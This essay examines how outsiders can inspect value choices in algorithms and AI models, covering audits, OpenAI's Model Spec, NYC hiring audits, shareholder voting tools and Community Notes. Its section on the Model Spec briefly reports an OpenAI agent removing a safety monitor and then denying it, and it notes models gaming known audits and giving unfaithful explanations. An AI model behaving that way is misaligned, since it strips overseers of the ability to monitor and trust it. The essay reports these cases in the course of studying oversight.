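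The investigator can also use the stored data to train a new screener. If it predicts the chosen outcome much better than the firm's does, the firm built its version carelessly or tampered with it. To learn whether a rejected applicant would have got the job with a high school diploma, the investigator can add the diploma to the applicant's record and run the firm's screener again. This gives an exact result, while a manager asked the same question could only guess.

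This kind of inspection requires records, but not an understanding of the code. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that reading a program can't, in general, reveal what it will do, so investigators have to run it. They want the law to make firms store the training data and every other component, and they warn that without such rules, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

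Changing one fact at a time can also mislead. If a score uses an applicant's neighbourhood but ignores race, changing the race on the form won't change the score, even though the neighbourhood may stand in for race. So an investigator also has to compare results across groups.

### Tracing a bias to its source

The best example of this kind of inspection is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicted patients' health-care costs. They reported that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving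 extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers then tried predicting targets other than cost alone, which reduced the bias by 84 percent, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

If doctors had chosen the patients using their own judgment, researchers might have found the same disparity, but they could hardly have traced it to a single decision or calculated what would happen if every doctor had decided differently. Both were possible with the algorithm because it had one target and the records contained both costs and signs of illness.

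The study didn't settle what the target should be, because a health system might want to cut costs. But after it, a health system with that aim would find it harder to describe the score as a measure of need.

### What outsiders can read in a language model

Kleinberg and colleagues limited their argument to systems whose trainer, screener and data are all "fixed, stored objects". A language model that votes on shareholder proposals fits that description badly. Its developer trained it on an enormous range of text and tasks without defining a good vote on lobbying disclosure, so an investigator has no target to examine for that decision.

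| Part of the system | Who can usually inspect it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The deployer, and the public if someone publishes it | How the model interprets vague words |
| Published statement of values | Anyone | Whether the model follows it |
| Outputs | Anyone who can use the model | How it answers questions nobody has tried |
| Training data and instructions to raters | The developer | Which of them caused a particular leaning |
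| Learned weights | The developer, or anyone if it releases them | What billions of numbers mean |
| Updates | The developer | When the behaviour changed, if it gave no notice |

A system prompt can be as easy to read as a voting guideline, and Grok's critics could point to a sentence in its system prompt. But vague words in a prompt, such as "burdensome", still get their meaning from training.

Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve this. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) report in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the reasoning that produced them. In this way a model resembles the manager in court, but a tester can rerun the model on an altered case as often as necessary.

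Updates limit how long such a test stays useful. If an auditor tests a model in March and the developer replaces it in April, the results describe a model no longer in use. A deployer can reduce the problem by staying on one version and repeating the tests before switching. Buyers can also require notice of updates in their contracts, as American federal agencies now do for changes that make a model more biased.

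### Values in a public document

Some developers publish the values they are trying to train into their models. OpenAI has done this since 2024 in its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and explains that it is mainly for people, rather than the model, to read.

OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. The Spec makes objectivity a default, so when *The Washington Post* found that the model behind ChatGPT leaned left, critics could compare that result with OpenAI's stated aim. If a company publishes no aim, its critics can't tell whether it wanted a slant.

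The Spec separates hard rules, which users and other companies can't override, from defaults, which they can. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But an asset manager that builds a voting tool on the same model could tell it to favour one side, and outsiders reading the Spec would not see that instruction.

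OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so critics can compare them. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026) had compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the "red lines", OpenAI's firmest commitments, had not changed, but that users could now override the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions. He also thought OpenAI was wrong to remove whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it had classed as guidance on style.

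Nobody could compare two versions of a news curator's values in this way, but the published text still leaves a lot open. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A farmer who reads that OpenAI values honesty and minimising harm doesn't learn how strong the evidence against a pesticide must be before the model calls it dangerous.

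The models also don't always do what the Spec describes. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the text, accidentally teach the opposite behaviour, or miss situations that arise only in real use. It adds that a model can learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Constantin (2026) recalls in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, the week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI has released tests of how closely its models follow the Spec, but it wrote both the tests and the Spec.

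### Why queries alone are not enough

Casper and colleagues compare what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access adds the model's learned weights, its internal activity, and the ability to train it further. Auditors may also get documents about how the developer built the model, including its code, training data and internal test results. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading private models relied mainly on black-box access.

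An auditor can find faults in a model by querying it, but no finite number of queries can prove that it has none. The results depend on which questions the auditor thinks of, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't tell from queries whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses more questions about one party than about the other, the cause could be the model's training or a list of blocked words that another team wrote.

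In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to please users who say they are conservative or liberal. With queries alone, the auditor can only compare answers across many conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't storing that information and so can't be acting on it.

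If a classifier could not detect a user's politics from a model's internal activity, that would be strong evidence of equal treatment. But this result will be rare with a capable model, which needs to remember what users say about themselves in order to answer them well. If the classifier succeeds, this shows only that the model has registered the user's politics. To find out whether this changes the model's answers, the auditor needs to run more queries, or experiments that alter its internal activity.

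For contested judgments, a developer's documents may be more useful to an auditor than the model's weights. Casper and colleagues note that an unrepresentative choice of people to produce training data can alert an auditor to particular social biases. The written instructions to those people might state outright a value choice that an auditor could only infer from thousands of queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs, at a minimum, the ability to query the system. Queries test the system people actually use and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. An audit may also need documents. For example, a shareholder group that suspects a voting tool of bias needs queries to show that the bias exists and documents to find out who introduced it.

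### A paired audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a voting tool treats companies differently according to the party they fund. The auditor collects proposals for lobbying reports, removes the companies' names and writes two versions of each case, identical except that most of the company's political donations went to Democrats in one and to Republicans in the other. The tool judges each version in a separate session, and the auditor compares the share of "For" votes between the two versions.

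The number of cases depends on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. If the tool votes "For" about half the time, a standard formula gives the number needed on each side as

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / *d*²,

where *d* is the gap. For a gap of five percentage points, *n* is about 1,570. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, which means that a tool with no gap would fail one audit in 20 by chance. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, which means that a tool with a true five-point gap would escape detection one time in five. Halving the gap to 2.5 points quadruples the number of cases, to about 6,280.

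The formula treats the cases on the two sides as unrelated, but the auditor uses the same proposals on both sides, so fewer may be enough. If the tool changes its vote in 15 percent of pairs, 10 percent in favour of one party's companies and 5 percent in favour of the other's, about 470 pairs will be enough to detect the five-point gap. But the auditor won't know beforehand how often the tool changes its vote, so 1,570 is the cautious choice.

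Rewording a proposal doesn't create an independent case. An auditor who rewrites 100 proposals 16 times each will have 1,600 texts, but if the tool nearly always votes the same way on every rewording of a proposal, those texts contain little more information than the original 100. Real proposals are also scarce. Lee and Souther, who used AI to check ISS against its own guidelines, had only 265 requests for lobbying reports from 13 years of meetings. Even if only 15 percent of pairs produced different votes, an auditor with 265 pairs could reliably detect a gap of just under seven percentage points, but not one of five.

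If the gap is larger than chance would explain, the party named in the text changed some votes. The gap doesn't show whether anyone intended this, whether the prompt or the training caused it, or which votes were wrong. The tool might be too lenient with one side's companies or too harsh on the other's, so the auditor should add a third version of the text that mentions no party.

The deployer might defend the gap by arguing that, if Republicans hold power, a company that funds them may have more influence to hide, so an investor could reasonably want more disclosure from it. The auditor can test this defence by changing which party is in power in the text. The defence fails if the tool is still tougher on companies that fund the same party.

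Finding no gap between the two parties' companies doesn't show that a tool is neutral. A tool that opposes every lobbying report treats both parties' companies alike but still favors boards in the argument over disclosure. A lean towards Democrats on climate lobbying could cancel out a lean towards Republicans on gun lobbying, leaving no overall gap. And if oil companies mostly fund one party, a rule that is hard on oil companies will affect that party's donors more, even if the tool has no information about donations.

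Nobody could run this audit on a human analyst, because the analyst would start to recognise the proposals long before the thousandth. The auditor still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable, since with enough cases even a half-point gap becomes statistically significant.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried to require such inspection. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

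The audit compares how often people of each sex and race advance. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.9. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published audit results. They found 116 audits from 31 organisations, including some vendors of the tools, but found them for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8.

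Many of the better ratios were unreliable, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people had applied in the example without stating their sex, and none had advanced. If they were all women, only 45 of 150 women advanced, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios in the real audits would be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28 percent would be.

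Other audits had little to do with the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer. One audit used made-up applicants whose scores came from a random number generator.

The law also lets employers decide whether it applies to them, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule people. An employer could conclude that its tool only advises a manager and publish nothing. A low number of audits therefore doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law.

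Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reviewed its first two years and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. Applicants often didn't know that AI was screening them, according to a newsletter from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so a system based on complaints is unlikely to work.

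The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But even perfect enforcement would produce only part of what Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. An impact ratio measures a tool's results, so it doesn't show that an employer trained the tool to find people who stay for five years, or why.

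### Trade secrets and the choice of auditor

Companies often resist deeper inspection because it could expose trade secrets. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to protect secrets during an audit. Auditors could design their tests on a mock model and have the developer run them on the real one. They could work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. They could also sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both thorough and secure.

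Many value choices could be made public. Publishing a voting tool's goal and system prompt would not let a competitor copy the underlying model. Publishing them might help companies write board statements that suit the tool, but the proxy adviser ISS faces the same problem and has published its guidelines for years.

In New York City, the employer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to choose data that make the tool look good. Gerchick and colleagues cite other researchers who worry about this. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

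The comptroller's staff, who didn't depend on employers for work, found many more problems than the city did, which is some evidence for giving the job to a public body. But for judgments that divide the parties, a government auditor would raise suspicions of its own, as civil liberties groups warned about federal tests of "ideological neutrality". One remedy would be to let each side write half of the test cases and have an outsider grade the answers without knowing which side wrote each case.

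### The right to contest a decision

Audits find patterns across thousands of decisions, but they usually can't show one rejected applicant whether the tool was wrong about her. Testing an altered version of her application can help. If it passes with two more years of experience, she knows what counted against her. But a better explanation won't resolve her objection if she spent those years raising children and thinks the employer shouldn't count them against her. For that, she needs somebody with the authority to make an exception or change the rule.

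New York City's Local Law 144 gives an applicant little help in contesting a score. Employers must tell candidates that they can request a different selection process or an accommodation. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites complaints about employers that skipped the required steps, not about scores that applicants consider unfair. European law goes further in some cases by letting people demand an explanation that may entitle them to a remedy.

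The power to see a value choice and the power to change it often belong to different people.

| Value choice | Who could see it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting cost instead of illness | Researchers with patients' records | The vendor and the health systems |
| Limiting the Wahl-O-Mat to eight parties at a time | Every user | The public agency, or a court |
| A hiring tool's goal in New York City | The vendor, and perhaps the employer | The vendor or the employer |
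| The Model Spec's rule on side effects | Anyone | OpenAI |

Volt could see the eight-party limit, but without a court to act on it, the party would have had only a well-founded complaint.

OpenAI invites the public to say where they disagree with the new Spec, and it has changed earlier versions in response to feedback. Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, other companies direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Five days after the revision, Mowshowitz could identify the rule that OpenAI had weakened, but he had no vote on whether to restore it.

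## Can the people affected choose the values themselves?

They can, but only partly. Fund investors, social media users and members of the public have all chosen values that a company or an algorithm then applied. But other people wrote the options, decided what would happen to anyone who didn't choose, or set the level of agreement required. Usually few of the people affected take part, and a decision that applies to everyone also binds those who opposed it.

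### Vanguard's menu

Since 2023, Vanguard, one of the largest managers of index funds, has let some of its investors decide how their share of a fund votes at company meetings. The SEC accepts this practice. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page lists five policies. Investors can follow each company board's recommendations, have their shares voted in the same proportions as other shareholders' votes, or use the fund's own policy. The other two come from proxy advisers. Egan-Jones's "wealth-focused" policy rejects environmental, social and political proposals unless they directly bring in revenue. Glass Lewis's ESG policy favours more disclosure on environmental, social and governance matters.

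Anyone who doesn't choose gets the fund's own policy, which its trustees adopt. In September, Vanguard (2026) reported that 507,000 investors had made a choice, up from 82,000 a year earlier. Nearly 22 million were eligible, so about 98 percent left the decision to the trustees. The investors who chose held $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets, or just under 4 percent.

In *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution*, Brav, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the policies' votes at eight Vanguard funds in the year to June 2025 and showed how much difference each choice made.

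| Policy | Share of participating money, 2026 | Votes that differed from Vanguard's own, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the board | 38% | 1.1% |
| Fund's own policy | 28% | None |
| Egan-Jones wealth-focused | 22% | 4.7% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 12% | 28.3% |
| Copy other shareholders | 1% | Not measured |

Two-thirds of the participating money went to policies that almost always produce the same vote. The differences are larger on proposals where ISS opposed management: about 10 percent for the board's policy, 28 percent for Egan-Jones and 50 percent for the ESG policy.

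In 2023, the ESG policy attracted 45 percent of participating money. That share later fell to 12 percent, but investors didn't necessarily change their minds. The early pilot was small, and by 2024 one of the pilot's five funds was an ESG fund. The percentages are also shares of money, not of investors. Among investors with Vanguard accounts, 38 percent of those under 30 chose the ESG policy, compared with 16 percent of those aged 62 to 80. Young people usually have less money invested, so the policy would probably look more popular if Vanguard counted every investor equally.

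Employers make some of the choices. Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors take part, and their plans cover more than a million people. Brav and colleagues point out that Vanguard lets a company with such a plan pick the policy. An employer could therefore choose to back company boards with its employees' savings.

### Buying the whole bundle

An investor who picks the ESG policy because of climate change also gets Glass Lewis's views on auditors. Under that policy, Glass Lewis opposes auditors who have served a company for 20 years or more, and it differed from Vanguard on 44 percent of votes to approve an auditor. Environmental and social proposals made up less than 2 percent of all votes in 2024.

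Investors could not have predicted every vote from the guidelines. Brav and colleagues examined 1,014 director elections in which Glass Lewis's ESG policy and its standard policy disagreed, and could find no reason in the guidelines for 350 of the ESG votes. Egan-Jones uses a proprietary model to judge executives' pay, so investors who choose its policy can't read the rule for judging pay at all.

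Brav and colleagues suggest letting investors choose a voting policy for a few subjects and leave the rest to the manager, which would help someone who cares only about climate. The researchers are less keen on an unlimited menu, because most investors have too little at stake in any one company to compare dozens of guidelines. With an unlimited menu, famous podcasters might also win votes without knowing much about corporate governance. But a short menu gives whoever writes it more power over which views investors can express.

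If everyone took part, the effect could be large. Brav and colleagues recalculated close votes from 2024 and 2025 as if all of Vanguard's investors had chosen policies in the same proportions as the participants, and sixteen results changed. At eBay, Vanguard opposed a proposal to make it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting. The proposal failed with 49.0 percent of the vote but would have passed with 55.2 percent under the investors' choices. At Tesla, Vanguard supported a proposal to let shareholders decide more matters by simple majority. It passed with 53.1 percent but would have failed with 49.6 percent. In both cases, splitting Vanguard's votes would have weakened the side Vanguard took. The calculation assumes that the other investors would choose as the early participants did, which is doubtful because people who opt in may hold stronger views.

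### One company, one decision

In May 2026, Exxon Mobil's shareholders voted on moving the company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas. Vanguard's *ExxonMobil redomiciliation* (2026) shows that the board's policy, Egan-Jones and Vanguard's own teams all supported the move. Glass Lewis's ESG policy opposed it, mainly because the new bylaws would effectively end shareholders' right to act by written consent. Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Is Headed Home* reports that the move passed with more than 70 percent support, although ISS and Glass Lewis had both advised against it.

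An investor who had chosen the ESG policy had her shares voted the way she wanted, but Exxon still moved its legal home from New Jersey to Texas. The company has to have the same legal home for all its shareholders, so individual choice let her influence the result but not get a different one from everyone else.

Individual choice can settle a dispute only when each person can have a different outcome. A website such as StemWijzer could let every voter choose the formula that matches them to a party without changing anyone else's advice. A lender couldn't let applicants choose how to weigh the facts in a credit score, because each would choose the weights that got them approved, and the lender or its other customers would pay for the defaults.

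Exxon also runs its own voting programme. Manifest's *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* reports that since September 2025 small shareholders have been able to give a standing instruction to vote with the board. Those who sign up have to override it themselves if they disagree on a particular vote. New York City's comptroller filed a proposal asking why the programme had no other option.

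### An AI representative for each investor

A language model could in principle learn what each investor wants and vote on every proposal separately, which would avoid the bundles. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose that a fund ask investors about their background, views and reasons. A model would estimate how likely each investor is to support each new proposal, and the fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the size of each investor's stake. Investors would receive an explanation of each vote and could correct their representative.

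The fund would still have choices to make, such as how to combine the model's predictions. Suppose Ann owns 60 percent of a small fund and Ben owns 40 percent. The model gives Ann a 40 percent chance of supporting a proposal and Ben a 90 percent chance. Weighting each probability by ownership and adding the results gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, or 60 percent support. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, Ann counts as a no and Ben as a yes, so support is 40 percent. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would vote for the proposal under the first method and against it under the second. Fulay and colleagues do not rule out either method.

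They also ask whether a representative should vote as investors would today or as they would after studying the question. Their proposal is a research plan and reports no tests on shareholders. In a separate study, *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the same distinction on 100 fictional American voters with biographies written by a language model.

A model acting as a "delegate" predicted how each person would vote. A model acting as a "trustee" scored how a yes and a no would affect that person over the short and long term, and the researchers combined the scores. On questions where experts disagree, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default, which is the answer it gave when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's agreement with its default rose from 63 to 83 percent. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent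 across the four models tested.

On questions with a strong expert consensus, the same method moved votes towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. A trustee may correct a voter's factual mistakes, but on a contested judgment it seems to replace the voter's values with its own. The votes of Republican and low-income profiles changed most. Developers have since replaced these models, and the voters were fictional, so nobody could ask them whether a model represented them well. A fund would have to repeat the test with current models and real investors.

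A delegate is safer for anyone who wants to keep the developer's values out of the vote, but it will also repeat views that an investor has thought about for only two minutes.

### Notes that both sides accept

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). Meta chose a similar system to replace its American fact-checkers.

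An algorithm then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a hidden axis by the note's position on it. The algorithm places raters near each other if they tend to like the same notes, without using any labels for who is on the left or the right. X shows a note only if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes several further checks. The 0.40 threshold dates back to the system's first version, described in *Birdwatch* (2022).

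Suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the axis and 10 are at −1, *μ* is 0.2, and nobody is unusually generous. The raters at +1 give note A an average rating of 0.9, and those at −1 give it 0.1. Each group gives note B an average of 0.7. For note A, *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ must equal 0.7 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ must equal −0.1, so *i*ₙ is 0.3 and *f*ₙ is 0.4.

| | Average of all ratings | General helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | Position on the axis (*f*ₙ) | Shown? |
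|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Note B | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

An ordinary vote would have favoured note A because one side had more raters. The algorithm attributes much of A's popularity to the note's politics. With a threshold of 0.25, X would show both notes, so whoever sets the threshold decides how much one-sidedness to tolerate.

The real algorithm also penalises large values of *i*ₙ, to avoid trusting a handful of ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. After *k* real ratings, note B's score would be roughly 0.5*k*/(*k* + 9), which reaches 0.40 only at 36 ratings. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the main model's other tests, about a third would have passed this one too with more ratings of the same quality. X could publish them sooner by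 weakening the penalty, but it would also publish more notes that later proved unpopular with one side.

### Accurate, late and often missing

The notes X publishes seem mostly accurate, at least on some subjects. Matthew Allen and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2024 that 97.5 percent of 205 sampled notes about COVID-19 vaccines were correct. Speed is a bigger problem. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by only about 12 percent over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened.

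*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 2.3 million notes and 213 million ratings and found that X had published only 10.85 percent of the notes. The rate was 27 percent for notes about scams but between 6 and 8 percent for notes about immigration, elections, and Israel and Gaza. The system therefore works best where people of every party already agree. A false post about an election will often have no note, and some readers may take that as a sign that the post is true.

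The choice of a single axis also matters. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second, largely separate axis of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But a note about vaccines that Democrats and Republicans rate alike can still go unpublished because people who distrust health agencies dislike it.

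X could require agreement on both axes, which would block more notes, or on either one, which would let more through. No one can tell from the ratings which rule is right. The ratings also come disproportionately from a small minority of very active raters. Critics can at least argue about these choices in detail, because X publishes the code and the ratings.

In July 2025, X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes, while human raters still decided which ones to show. AI can respond to a post within minutes and cover posts that no volunteer has noticed. But many notes already go unshown only because too few people rate them, and if AI adds more notes without attracting more raters, each note will get fewer ratings. An AI writer that learns from the ratings may also get better at finding wording that both sides accept. That would be useful when a volunteer has made a correct point in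 an insulting way. It would be less useful when one side rejects the point itself, because the AI could then win both sides' approval only by leaving the point out.

### Asking the public to write the rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote.

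Polis scores a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, which favours statements that every group supports. If 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 60 percent of each group supports scores 0.36, although the two groups' average rate of agreement is the same.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests than the other model, did about as well at language and mathematics, and had similar political leanings.

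The participants disagreed most clearly about whether AI should put the common good above individual rights or individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither position won enough support across the groups to be included in the constitution. The model still had to answer questions about taxes or vaccination, where individual liberty and the common good conflict, so its answers had to come from elsewhere in its training.

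The organisers also kept a good deal of power. They recruited only Americans, screened them for some familiarity with AI, wrote the opening statements, removed some of the public's statements, and reworded the successful ones as instructions. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's constitution as a whole, but in 2024 it used one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

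In three trials in 2023, Andrew Konya and colleagues gave the public a final vote on policies for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. According to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), the organisers selected policies from the public's responses and had experts of their choice refine them. The public then discussed and voted on each policy and on the whole set. Between 75 and 81 percent of participants supported the results, with at least 70 percent support in each political party. Participants could reject a policy in the final vote, but the organisers chose which policies reached it.

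In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should respond to difficult requests, and compared their views with its Model Spec. It then made some changes to bring the spec closer to their views and declined to make others. The survey averaged about 50 people per country, which was enough to identify a rule that people in many places disliked, but not to learn much about what Kenyans or Brazilians wanted.

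The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales and the political theorist Hélène Landemore have proposed a similar process for shareholder votes. A fund would invite about 150 randomly chosen investors to hear from experts, discuss trade-offs and write guidelines for the manager. Unlike investors who pick from Vanguard's menu, they could write their own option, and they would have time to learn what it would cost. But people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline, and Brav and colleagues worry that interested parties could bribe the members. The fund would also have to choose the experts and decide what to do if 80 members wanted companies to disclose their lobbying and 70 did not.
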